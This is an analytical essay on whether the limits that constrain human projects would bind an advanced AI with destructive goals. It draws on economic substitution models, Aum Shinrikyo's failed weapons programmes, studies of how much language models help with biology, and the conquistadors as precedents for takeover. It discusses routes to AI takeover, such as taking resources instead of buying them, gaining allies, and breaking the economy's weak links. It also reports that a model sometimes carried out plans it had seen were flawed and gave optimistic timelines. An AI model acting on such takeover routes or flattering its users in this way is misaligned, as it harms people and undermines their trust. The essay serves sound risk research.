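# Whether the limits on human power would also bind advanced AI

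## What limits an intelligent agent, and what it would mean for AI to be exempt

Some AI researchers and heads of AI companies think that an advanced AI system could one day kill or disempower most of humanity. They usually start from the worry that engineers might build a system whose goals conflict with human survival. But an agent with harmful goals does damage only if it has the means to carry them out. Clever people and large institutions usually fall short of very ambitious goals because they lack money, materials, helpers, time or information. Much of the disagreement about AI risk is about whether an advanced AI would face the same limits.

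A destructive goal here means one whose pursuit would kill or disempower people on a large scale, whether or not harm is the aim. A system that set out to cover the world's farmland with solar panels would have a destructive goal even if nothing in its design concerned people.

### Four kinds of constraint

An instrumental constraint is a limit on the means available to an agent, whatever its goal. For example, a petrol shortage can constrain both a hospital and a bank robber.

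Resource constraints concern materials, energy, machines, land, and the time that physical processes take. A baker can't make bread without flour, however good the recipe. Organisational constraints appear when a job needs more than one person. Someone who runs one excellent restaurant may open nine more and find within a year that each kitchen is cooking its own version of her menu. Economic constraints concern money and other people's willingness to sell. A carpenter may know which workshop would double his trade but be unable to get it because the bank turns down the loan. Informational constraints apply when an agent lacks a fact that it can't work out by thinking alone. A doctor who needs a blood test to tell two illnesses apart has to wait just as long for the laboratory no matter how brilliant she is.

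The kinds overlap, since money buys flour and blood tests, and most agents face all four at once, but they rarely matter equally. The binding constraint is the limit that decides the outcome, so that more of anything else changes little. A second oven doesn't help the baker if there is no flour. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives a military example in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay on the good that AI could do. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and hiring more pilots doesn't help much once the planes run out. He thinks people should likewise ask how much being smarter helps with a task, and how soon.

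More intelligence often adds little power, because intelligence is one input among several and something else is scarcer. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an average person in present-day America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's power comes mostly from the intelligence of people who lived between Alice's time and his, and from the banks, telephones and trading partners he shares with everyone else. Single large projects also need more than individual intelligence. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with a genius like John von Neumann working on it.

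Grace reports that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, an advantage far short of world domination. Earnings are a weak measure of power, though, since plenty of clever people don't prioritize money. Grace also uses chess to answer the objection that humans are too alike in ability for comparisons among them to show much about a much smarter machine. The human range isn't tiny at least in chess, where about 2,000 rating points separate the best human players from the worst, while rough guesses put the distance from random moves to amateur play at 400 to 2,800.

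This is decent evidence about single minds but much weaker evidence about large numbers of them, as Grace accepts. She guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing written human knowledge and at coordinating with one another. She also treats the total amount of AI thinking as an open empirical question. In her view, systems that together amount to slightly more than one von Neumann probably can't take over the world, while systems that amount to a million human civilisations probably can. Even then, much would depend on what people allow the systems to have. A human genius can draw a salary, own property and hold office, but an AI whose earnings go to its owners has no savings to build on.

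The benefit of greater intelligence is also limited by a task's headroom, the gap between the best human performance and the best performance possible. Noughts and crosses has none, because a competent adult already plays it perfectly. Weather forecasting may have little, because small errors in the starting data grow so fast that a far better forecaster could predict the weather only slightly further ahead. Grace guesses that headroom is large overall, while the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have predicted that it is small in forecasting and persuasion.

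### Where the dispute sits

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, reduce the case for danger to two premises:

1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.

Humanity survives if either premise fails, and the paper describes four ways that could happen. The first premise fails if scientific barriers stop anyone from building such systems, or if governments ban the research. The second fails if the systems' goals give them no reason to destroy humanity, or if people can reliably detect and disable the systems that do have a reason.

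Arguments from constraints are objections to the first premise. Cappelen and colleagues use "extremely powerful" to mean having the kind of capabilities required to threaten humanity's survival. A system could outthink every human and still lack these capabilities if the threat also required factories, money or allies that it couldn't get.

A constraint story doesn't quite match any of the four stories that Cappelen and colleagues describe. In their story of scientific barriers, researchers never work out how to build the dangerous machine, whereas in a constraint story they build a brilliant machine that then gets stuck. Cappelen and colleagues leave room for such additions. In later replies to critics, they accept that their method gives an upper bound on the risk, though they doubt that it overshoots by much. If each of the four safeguards in their stories has a 50% chance of working when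 the previous ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 6.25%. A fifth safeguard with the same odds would halve that to about 3%.

Two features of their argument make it harder to rely on constraints. They consider a period of a few thousand years, so a shortage that holds an AI back for fifty years only postpones the problem. They also describe a route to danger that needs no superior intellect, which they call "supernumerosity": millions of AIs of roughly human ability control large parts of the economy and weapons systems. In that scenario people have already given AIs control of resources such as factories, so arguments that an AI couldn't acquire them don't apply.

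### Exemption as a claim about substitution

An exemption claim is an argument that a given constraint on people and institutions would not bind advanced AI, or would bind it much less. Such a claim is hard to assess when stated this loosely. Economists' standard way to make it more precise is a production function, which gives the output that each combination of inputs produces.

Take two inputs: intelligence, I, and everything else, K, which stands for machines, materials, money, helpers and data. Give them equal weights and start both at 1, so that output is also 1. The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. (Formally, it is the percentage by which users shift the ratio of the two inputs when their relative price changes by one per cent.) If σ stays the same at every scale, output is

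(0.5 × I^r + 0.5 × K^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ.

With σ = 0.5 this becomes 1/(0.5/I + 0.5/K). With σ = 1 the formula needs a limit, and output is the square root of I × K. Now hold K at 1 and let only intelligence grow:

| Intelligence | Output, σ = 0.5 | Output, σ = 1 | Output, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |
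| Unlimited | 2 | No ceiling | No ceiling |

At σ = 0.5, even unlimited intelligence only doubles output. At σ = 2, a hundredfold increase in intelligence raises output about thirtyfold, and further increases continue to raise it substantially. Claiming that AI is exempt means claiming that intelligence can replace the missing input, so that one of the columns on the right applies.

That is a strong claim if taken literally. If K is zero in the last column, where intelligence is 100, output is still 25, so thought alone produces results without any machines, materials or helpers. Nobody thinks steel can be made that way. The claim is less absurd for other inputs. Better analysis can sometimes replace another experiment, and a better design can do the same job with less metal.

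Intelligence can still matter a great deal when σ is below 1. An elasticity below 1 guarantees a ceiling on output, but not a low one. With equal weights, the ceiling is 1.2 at σ = 0.2, 2 at 0.5, 16 at 0.8 and 512 at 0.9. Whether the ceiling prevents an agent from reaching a goal depends on how much output the goal requires. If σ is 0.5, tripling intelligence is enough for a plan that needs an output of 1.5, but no amount of intelligence is enough for one that needs 3.

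This toy model treats intelligence as a quantity that can be multiplied, which makes most sense if "a hundred times the intelligence" means a hundred times as much thinking of a given quality. It also holds K fixed, although an AI that builds machines or earns money changes K.

Nobody has measured σ for taking over the world. Economists have tried to measure it for AI research, where the inputs are researchers' labour and the computing power for experiments, but their estimates vary widely. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024 to estimate how the firms' ratio of computing power to staff changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages. Its basic model gives an elasticity of 2.58, which means labour and computing replace each other easily. A second version replaces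 raw computing power with the number of experiments a firm could run at close to the size of its largest models, which keep growing. The estimate then falls to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean no substitution at all.

Both numbers rest on only 27 observations, each of one firm in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every firm spent a third as much on research computing as on training, a ratio that a news outlet had reported for OpenAI in 2024. They say it isn't obvious which model is right. Almost the whole range of values in the table therefore remains possible, even though this is an industry that economists can observe.

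Other writers assume a value for σ and calculate the result. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the middle case, σ = 1, for thinking versus physical labour and equipment. It gives thinking a weight of 0.7, because labour accounts for about 70% of research spending. A hundredfold increase in thinking then yields about 25 times the research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses σ = 0.61. At any given level of AI capability, abundant computing can raise research output only to a limit, because people still have to do the remaining tasks. Most of the gain comes from AI becoming able to do more of the tasks. By the paper's formula, the limit is about six times what the researchers would produce alone if AI can do half of the tasks, and roughly 370 times if it can do nine tenths.

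Jones and Tonetti assume an elasticity of substitution below 1 between tasks across the economy, so even infinite output of some tasks would leave total production finite. They call the slow tasks that limit it "weak links". In their 2026 simulation, automation speeds up growth, but output is only 4% higher in 2040 and 19% higher in 2060 than it would have been without the speed-up. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) thinks much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers comes from their attitudes to such bottlenecks.

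Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) replies that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. If general-purpose robots do the slow jobs, then K grows along with intelligence and there is no shortage to substitute for. This is an economic version of the claim that AI would be exempt, and it is reasonable about the long run. But it assumes the robots already exist, and people would first have to build them with today's factories and workers.

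### Amodei's limiting factors

Amodei has a particular kind of system in mind when he asks what would hold intelligence back. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can do anything that a person can do through a computer, including directing people and operating laboratory equipment. Its developers can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls it "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and he rejects both the idea that it would transform the world within days and the idea that it would change very little. His guess at what would limit it has five entries:

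- The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to happen in sequence, each building on the last.
- The need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
- Intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system even an enormous increase in computing power extends a prediction only a little.
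- Constraints from humans, such as laws, the rules for clinical trials, and people's reluctance to change their habits.
- Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum of energy.

He expects most of these limits to weaken. In the short run the other inputs heavily constrain intelligence, but over time intelligence "increasingly routes around" all of them except physical laws. Researchers might, for example, develop a way to learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals. In the production function, this would mean that σ is low now and higher in twenty years.

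His evidence comes from biology, where he once worked. He estimates that a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of the field's progress. The same few people often make these discoveries, and some come long after they were possible. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial defence system behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but took another 25 years to see that they could repurpose it for general gene editing. Delays like that suggest that insight was the scarce input. However, CRISPR is an example favourable to his argument, because the missing idea concerned material that laboratories already had.

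Some readers think Amodei concedes too much to the limits. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* doesn't see how anyone could be confident that there are no ways to speed up or circumvent most of his bottlenecks. That is a fair objection to such confidence, but our uncertainty isn't evidence that the bottlenecks can be sped up or circumvented.

Amodei wrote the list with beneficial projects in mind, and it needs adjusting for destructive ones. Constraints from humans bind partly because a well-behaved AI would respect them, and he notes that an AI without such scruples is a different case. Money isn't on the list, presumably because his country of geniuses starts out with a datacenter and its running costs covered. *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), his essay on the dangers, keeps the same definition of powerful AI, but an AI acting against its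 owners would soon have to find its own datacenter.

### The main exemption claims

Six arguments recur for thinking that the ordinary limits would not hold, or would hold only loosely:

- Copying: once developers have trained one capable system, they or the system can run millions of copies, so skilled helpers are never scarce.
- Speed: at 10 to 100 times human pace, a year's thinking takes between four days and five weeks.
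- Unity of purpose: copies of one system share one goal, so they don't shirk, quarrel or defect as employees do.
- Taking instead of buying: an agent with no regard for law can steal money, computing power or machines.
- New technology: better science can replace a scarce input, or produce a weapon that nobody has a defence against.
- Destruction is easier than construction: a plan to wreck something may need far fewer inputs than a plan to build it.

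An AI's possible advantages over humans would ease different constraints. Copying and unity of purpose would ease organisational ones, and Grace's comparison of AI systems with companies partly tests how much they would help. An AI that took resources instead of buying them would avoid economic constraints, which answers Mueller's objection that an AI bent on making paperclips would have to pay for its materials. Speed would save only thinking time, so a million fast copies of a doctor would still have to wait for a blood test unless new technology gave them a quicker one.

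The last claim is unusual because it accepts that the limits are real. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive, because the tasks humans still do limit overall productivity. But when a system depends on every part, breaking one part takes little effort and does a lot of harm. His example is a bad actor who uses an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

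The production function gives the same result. If intelligence stays at 1 and 90% of everything else is destroyed, output falls to 43% of its old level with σ = 2, and to 18% with σ = 0.5. So the low elasticity that caps what an AI could build also makes the human economy easier to damage, and a sceptic who finds weak links reassuring has to accept that fragility too. How much this helps an AI with a destructive goal depends on how many links it would have to break. Killing or disempowering most of humanity would take far more than hacking a bank, and breaking enough links at once, while people are repairing them, could be a large project with shortages of its own.

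## Aum Shinrikyo: a rich organisation that failed at mass killing

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious sect that tried to kill large numbers of people with biological and chemical weapons in the first half of the 1990s. It had most of what would-be mass killers lack: money, thousands of followers, several trained scientists and, for years, little trouble from the police. It still killed far fewer people than it meant to.

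Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) give a detailed account in *Aum Shinrikyo*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, and his team interviewed and wrote to former leaders of the sect, some of them on death row. The team acknowledges that these witnesses had incomplete memories and their own points of view. The head of the biological programme never spoke to the team.

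### Money, members and scientists

Chizuo Matsumoto, who later took the name Shoko Asahara, started the group as a Tokyo yoga studio in 1984. It had about 4,000 members by the end of 1989. By 1995 it had about 10,000 in Japan, according to *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* by Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the Danzig study. A 1995 US Senate staff statement, reproduced in Ephesians 511 Blog's *The Aum Shinrikyo yoga cult* (2013), gives 40,000 to 60,000 members worldwide, with three times as many in Russia as in Japan. The two sources agree at the lower end of that range, since 10,000 members in Japan and three times as many in Russia make 40,000.

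The sect's wealth is harder to estimate. Followers who took vows gave it everything they owned, and Japanese police concluded that it had over $1 billion in assets at its height, according to the Mackenzie Institute's *Terrorism Profiles*. That figure is for assets rather than cash, and the sect seems to have been much poorer when its weapons work began. An election campaign in 1990 cost it about $7 million, enough to threaten its finances for a while. Even so, it was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons.

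Several leaders had scientific training. Hideo Murai had studied physics and worked in research at Kobe Steel. Masami Tsuchiya had a master's degree in chemistry, and Tomomasa Nakagawa was a doctor. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological programme, had done graduate research on viruses at Kyoto University.

Asahara at first taught that his followers could prevent the end of the world. Later he taught that only they would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about. Defeat in a parliamentary election helped push him to this last belief. He and 24 other members stood, and none won a seat. Asahara got 1,783 votes out of about 500,000. Soon afterwards he ordered his scientists to obtain a biological weapon.

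### What the weapons did

The biological programme apparently never harmed anyone. In 1990 the sect released its first product at targets that included the Japanese parliament, Narita airport and two American naval bases. Asahara had told his followers to escape the coming disaster by attending a seminar on a remote island. There was no disaster, but about 1,000 people attended and many took vows. One member fell into a tank of the product and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of illness.

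The sect tried again in 1993 with a different agent. Neighbours complained about the smell and police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack two years later. Bleek reports that Asahara concluded from the failures that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

The chemical programme did kill people. Members released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995. The subway attack killed 13 people. Zanders, in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, counts more than 5,500 injured, while Danzig and colleagues write that hospitals treated 6,000. The two attacks together killed 20 people, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a news report on the launch of the study's first edition.

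That toll is terrible, but it is small for a sect that wanted to hasten the apocalypse, and far short of killing everyone. The sect had also built a factory to make sarin. The first edition of the study said that mass production had yielded a small quantity, but the second concludes that the factory never reached production and that the sarin came from laboratory work. Nakagawa thought that the sect would have managed mass production within a few more years.

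### Which limits mattered

Money wasn't the main obstacle, and neither was a shortage of followers. The sect ran both programmes under the same leader and with the same secrecy, so those can't fully explain why one programme failed outright and the other didn't. Staffing explains some of the difference. Tsuchiya was a chemist working on chemistry, whereas Endo was a virologist working with bacteria. At the launch of the study, Danzig said that "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab", while a properly trained person can make a chemical agent by following a recipe. (The comparison isn't clean, because the chemists also had an easier time finding equipment.)

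Endo lacked tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. For example, a baker can tell from the feel of the dough that it needs another ten minutes, a skill her recipe book doesn't contain. This informational constraint is awkward because more reading or thinking doesn't remove it. The usual remedy is to hire someone who already has the skill.

The sect couldn't easily recruit outside experts, because a new expert might have gone to the police. About a dozen people in the inner circle did most of the sensitive work. Danzig and colleagues describe a dilemma in which keeping the work inside the leadership protected the secret but cut the programmes off from the skills they needed. The sect also liked to make things itself even when it could have obtained them faster from outside, partly for secrecy and partly because its leaders thought that making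 them was quicker and cheaper.

Secrecy and hierarchy also kept out criticism. Asahara's authority made it easy to start programmes and give them resources, but it left the decisions to people who were badly placed to make them. His lieutenants exaggerated the progress of their pet projects to please him, so the reports that reached him were inaccurate. This is roughly the reverse of control loss, in which orders drift from a leader's intentions as they pass down an organisation.

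Members who doubted openly were in danger. When a member who knew about a concealed death wanted to leave, Asahara had him killed. When Nakagawa became depressed after helping to murder a lawyer and his family, Asahara shut him in a tiny cell for a month with videos of sermons playing all day. These punishments were for disloyalty and doubts about the killings, and accounts of the weapons work describe flattery more than punishment for bad news. But anyone who had seen how Asahara treated doubters had good reason to report success.

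The sect also rushed its work. Time is a resource, but the sect mostly created its own shortage of it. Twice it moved to large-scale production without evidence that it had anything harmful to produce. Nakagawa's own animal tests had suggested that the first product didn't work, though he found the results somewhat ambiguous, and the sect released it anyway. Bleek also describes short attention spans. Members looked into plasma guns, giant mirrors in space and earthquake machines, and the sect bought land in Australia where it hoped to find uranium.

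The police also set back the sect's weapons work unintentionally. In autumn 1990 they arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The sect took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled its weapons facilities, which the police didn't know about. It didn't revive the biological programme until 1992.

Bleek argues that the biological programme faced several obstacles, and that if the sect had cleared one, the next would probably have stopped it. If so, tacit knowledge was not the only binding constraint. More generally, removing one constraint can improve a project's chances and still leave it likely to fail. Suppose that a project has four steps and a group has a one-in-three chance at each. The group will succeed about 1.2% of the time. An adviser who makes one step certain triples that to about 3.7%.

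Persistence makes success more likely, since a group that fails can try again. Danzig and colleagues are more impressed by the sect's persistence than reassured by its mistakes. In their view, it got as far as it did despite bizarre beliefs, wasted resources and many management errors, and a more competent group might get further.

### Did governments do better?

One sect is weak evidence for a general rule. State bioweapons programmes had far more money and did not have to fear their own police. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2014) studied them in *Barriers to bioweapons*, using archives and interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists. She found that the programmes rarely achieved the results their sponsors expected, however much the sponsors invested. She subtitles her chapter on the American programme "scientific progress, operational failure" and the one on the Soviet programme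 "failed integration".

She argues that specialised knowledge matters more in bioweapons work than in many other kinds of engineering, because living organisms are sensitive to handling and behave unpredictably. She regards lack of access to that knowledge as the greatest barrier to making bioweapons. In his review *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, Adalja (2015), a physician who lectures on the subject, finds her case convincing. Audiences used to ask him why nobody had carried out a large biological attack if the weapons were so easy to make, and he had never been satisfied with his answer.

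Organisation mattered in the state programmes too. In an earlier article of the same name, Ouagrham-Gormley argues that management, the way work is organised and the social setting can help or hinder a programme, and that they constrained Aum Shinrikyo and South Africa's small programme as well as larger ones. Covert programmes suffer most because secrecy stops knowledge from spreading. Tacit knowledge and organisation are therefore related obstacles, because people pick up practical skills by working next to someone who has them, and an organisation that keeps its staff apart prevents this.

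The retired specialists she interviewed may overrate how irreplaceable specialists are. Still, the disappointing results don't depend on their opinion of themselves, and they occurred in countries that had plenty of money and could recruit openly trained scientists. This supports the view that foolishness wasn't the only reason Aum Shinrikyo failed.

### What an AI adviser would change

An AI adviser would most obviously help with secrecy. Endo couldn't consult a bacteriologist without letting another person into the plot, but a similar group today could put its questions to a language model. This weakens the dilemma that Danzig and colleagues describe, though how much depends on who runs the model. A commercial provider can screen conversations for dangerous requests, but no outsider would be screening them if the group ran the model on its own computers.

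An AI adviser could also supply the criticism that Asahara never heard, because the sect couldn't demote or imprison it. But he would have had to listen to it, and current models, like his lieutenants, aren't reliably blunt. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, describes a tendency to build on whatever framing the user supplies. The model sometimes detected a flaw in a plan and carried out the plan anyway, and it offered optimistic timelines that expert reviewers repeatedly made it revise.

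Tacit knowledge is the harder test, and Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report an experiment on it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, five tasks that together model the work of producing a virus. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. A random half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading language models of the time with their safety filters switched off. Nobody taught either group the techniques, and the staff who assessed the results didn't know which participants had used the models.

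The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models completed them (5.2%), against five of the 76 in the internet group, who had no language models (6.6%). The difference is too small to mean anything. However, so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The organisers calculated that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the language-model group to finish.

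Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all the tasks in an analysis they hadn't planned. It suggests that language models make success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval is wide enough to allow for no effect or some harm, but the estimated probability of a benefit is about 86%. People with language models also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they didn't finish.

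The trial's evidence for the importance of tacit knowledge is more mixed than its headline result suggests. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single language model, which fits the idea that people learn manual skills better by watching than by reading. But growing cells, which the organisers had expected to be hard because it relies on such skills, was the easiest of the three core tasks. More than half of the internet group and 69% of the people with language models managed it without a teacher. The models helped less with a task that required analysing genetic sequences and choosing the right materials, and often gave wrong answers on it. Some of what held novices back was therefore a lack of ordinary written knowledge, which the models of 2025 got wrong and later models may well get right.

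The trial was also easier in important ways than doing the work in reality. The organisers supplied a working laboratory and materials, split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them. But the participants had only four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image to the model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

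Four months later Anthropic gave a more alarming assessment, writing that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The company uses two thresholds. A model passes the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use a known weapon with catastrophic potential. It passes the higher one if it can replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as past the lower threshold, though it admitted that this was hard to establish. It judged that the model fell short of the higher one, but much less clearly than earlier models had.

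Its strongest evidence on replacing experts came from a harmless exercise. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat all the teams that had one. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

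There were only six teams, and all of them had the model, so the estimate of time saved depends on the graders' judgement. The teams produced plans that nobody had to carry out in a laboratory. In a separate exercise on catastrophic scenarios, every team's plan had critical gaps.

Anthropic's statement and the trial are compatible because they concern different users, tasks and models. Hong and colleagues tested whether beginners could do bench work with the help of mid-2025 models. Anthropic assessed what a 2026 model adds to a team that already has money and expertise. It found that the model was more useful to users who knew more, since they could ask better questions and catch its mistakes. Hong and colleagues suggest much the same explanation for their own result, that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. In production-function terms, these models look more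 like a complement to expertise than a substitute for it. The rice exercise is a partial exception, because the model seemed to replace one kind of expert knowledge for people who already had another.

Aum Shinrikyo had a virologist, a doctor, a chemist and millions of dollars, so it would have been closer to Anthropic's well-resourced actor than to the undergraduates in the trial. Endo might have learned early on from a good model that his product was useless. It is much less certain that the sect would then have succeeded, because it ignored its own test results and better advice alone doesn't give anyone laboratory practice. In its September 2026 report on the successor, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic still named rare expert talent as the limiting factor in developing new weapons and judged, with some uncertainty, that the model couldn't replace it.

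An AI pursuing a destructive goal of its own, rather than advising people, could plan without having to please a leader like Asahara, and it could draw on expert knowledge without recruiting experts. But it would need people or machines to do the physical work, and each person it approached could report it. The sect's history suggests that this risk would offer only limited protection. Ordinary members helped to staff its weapons facilities, and Bleek thinks that many of them probably didn't know what they were working on.

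## Cortés, Pizarro and chess at odds: when skill beats greater resources

Aum Shinrikyo failed despite having plenty of money and followers, while some of the Spanish and Portuguese conquerors of the early sixteenth century defeated states with far greater resources than their own. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) uses these conquests as evidence that an AI with few resources could take over a much stronger world.

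Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at AI Impacts, used the conquests to rebut the argument that a new AI, starting in a laboratory with little money and no army, could win only if its technology outweighed everyone else's combined strength. He thinks they show that a much smaller advantage is sometimes enough.

### Three small forces

| Commander | Campaign | Own troops | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
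| Hernán Cortés | Mexico, 1519–1521 | About 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons at the start | The Aztec empire, several million people |
| Francisco Pizarro | Peru, from 1532 | 168 soldiers at the start | The Inca empire, more than nine million people |
| Afonso de Albuquerque | Indian Ocean, 1506–1513 | Usually about 1,000 European soldiers | Port cities and the empires behind them |

The Inca population figure comes from a Macmillan history textbook and the rest from Kokotajlo. Unlike Cortés and Pizarro, Afonso wanted to hold strategic ports rather than conquer whole empires. He also got more support from home than they did, and his enemies sometimes had more cannons than he had.

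Defying his superiors, Cortés landed in Yucatán in April 1519 and destroyed his ships so that his men couldn't retreat. On the way to the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, he fought some local groups and allied with others that resented Aztec rule. The capital was an island city of more than 200,000 people. The emperor received him warily. Cortés took the emperor hostage in his own palace and ruled the city through him.

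Then a Spanish force twice the size of Cortés's landed on the coast to arrest him. He left 200 men to guard the emperor, marched to the coast, beat the new arrivals in a surprise attack and added the survivors to his army. Meanwhile the people of the capital had begun to rebel, and soon after he returned they besieged him in the palace. In the summer of 1520 the Spaniards killed the emperor, by Kokotajlo's account, and fought their way out of the city overnight with heavy losses.

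The Spaniards found shelter in Tlaxcala, a state hostile to the Aztecs, and together with the Tlaxcalans launched a general uprising. Some cities stayed loyal to Tenochtitlan, some stayed neutral, and some joined Cortés and later left him. Smallpox killed people on every side. By the final assault in May 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards, 16 cannons and 13 boats, along with 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors. The defenders had 80,000 to 300,000 warriors and 400 boats. Tenochtitlan fell that August. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with their allies and took control of the whole region.

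Pizarro followed a similar plan. He approached the Inca emperor with promises of peace, ambushed him, and gave orders through him for months before killing him. He then allied with some Inca generals to take the capital, Cuzco.

Kokotajlo accepts that the invaders' technology mattered, but he doesn't think it was overwhelming. In a follow-up talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he points out that their guns took about two minutes to reload and that many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. He also imagines Cortés giving all his equipment to 500 local warriors, training them to use it and leaving. He doubts they would have conquered Mexico, even though they knew the country much better.

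Kokotajlo guesses that the missing factor was skill in strategy and diplomacy, which the invaders had learned from experience. Pizarro could copy Cortés's example, and the Portuguese had been seizing ports and building forts around Africa for a century. This explanation is slightly awkward for an argument about AI, because experience isn't the same as intelligence and looks more like the tacit knowledge that Aum Shinrikyo's scientists couldn't get by reading. Kokotajlo notices this problem and suggests that greater intelligence might give an AI the same benefits. That may be right, since an AI could study every recorded campaign in history, but the conquests aren't evidence for it.

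### What the historians say

Kokotajlo says he isn't a historian. For decades, historians have attacked the story that a few Spaniards beat an empire, and Dyck (2024) reviews eight of their recent books in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*. Dyck says it is misleading to ask how a small group of Spaniards defeated the armies of huge empires, because the group wasn't small. It included free and enslaved Africans and far larger numbers of indigenous people.

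The best-known of these books is Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003). According to Publishers Weekly's summary, the conquistadors' allies vastly outnumbered them, and the conquest was in many respects a civil war between native peoples. Kokotajlo's figures also show that Spaniards were heavily outnumbered by their allies, making up little more than 1% of the army that took Tenochtitlan even on the lowest estimate of the allies' numbers.

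Restall offers five factors that together explain the outcome better than Spanish genius does. According to the study guide publisher SuperSummary, the first is epidemic disease, which weakened both empires, and another is disunion among the indigenous peoples. The news outlet ICT reports that Spanish steel is also on his list. The Incas had an epidemic and a civil war at the same time, and the emperor had only just defeated his brother when Pizarro arrived.

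Disease is the most disputed of these factors. Kokotajlo read several histories after readers raised it, and he still thinks it had fairly little to do with Cortés's victory. Smallpox struck only after the Spaniards had fled the capital, it killed their allies as well as their enemies, and the defenders still fielded a huge army. Afonso had no epidemic to help him. Some newer historians also play down disease, but they play down technology too. One of them, R. Alan Covey, describes Incas who captured horses and forced Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder.

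The conquests also took longer than the quick fall of the capitals suggests. Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet ruler, rebelled and wiped out four columns of reinforcements. Spanish control of Peru wasn't complete until 1572. In Guatemala, the Kaqchikel first allied with the invaders and then rose against them twice.

These corrections show that five hundred men did not defeat several million by themselves, so the conquests aren't evidence that a clever minority can overpower a vast majority alone. Kokotajlo's claim is slightly different. He describes takeover as a diplomatic process in which the weaker party starts small, wins a fight, gains allies and uses them in the next fight. The presence of a hundred thousand Tlaxcalans and others in Cortés's army supports that account. Cortés lacked soldiers, food and local knowledge, and he got all three from local allies. In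 the terms used earlier, he persuaded the owners of K to lend it to him rather than replacing it with intelligence.

The allies had their own plans, though. Restall now regrets the phrase "native allies", because local leaders often formed the alliances themselves. The Tlaxcalans were fighting their own war, and a band of well-armed foreigners was useful to them. Stefan Rinke, another historian Dyck reviews, treats the fall of Tenochtitlan as the climax of a larger Mesoamerican war. If so, much of the credit for the victory belongs to the people who supplied most of the army, and the question is how the Spaniards ended up in charge afterwards. Part of the answer is that more Spaniards kept coming. Kokotajlo also grants that the claim to represent a great king may have been crucial for getting an audience with the emperors.

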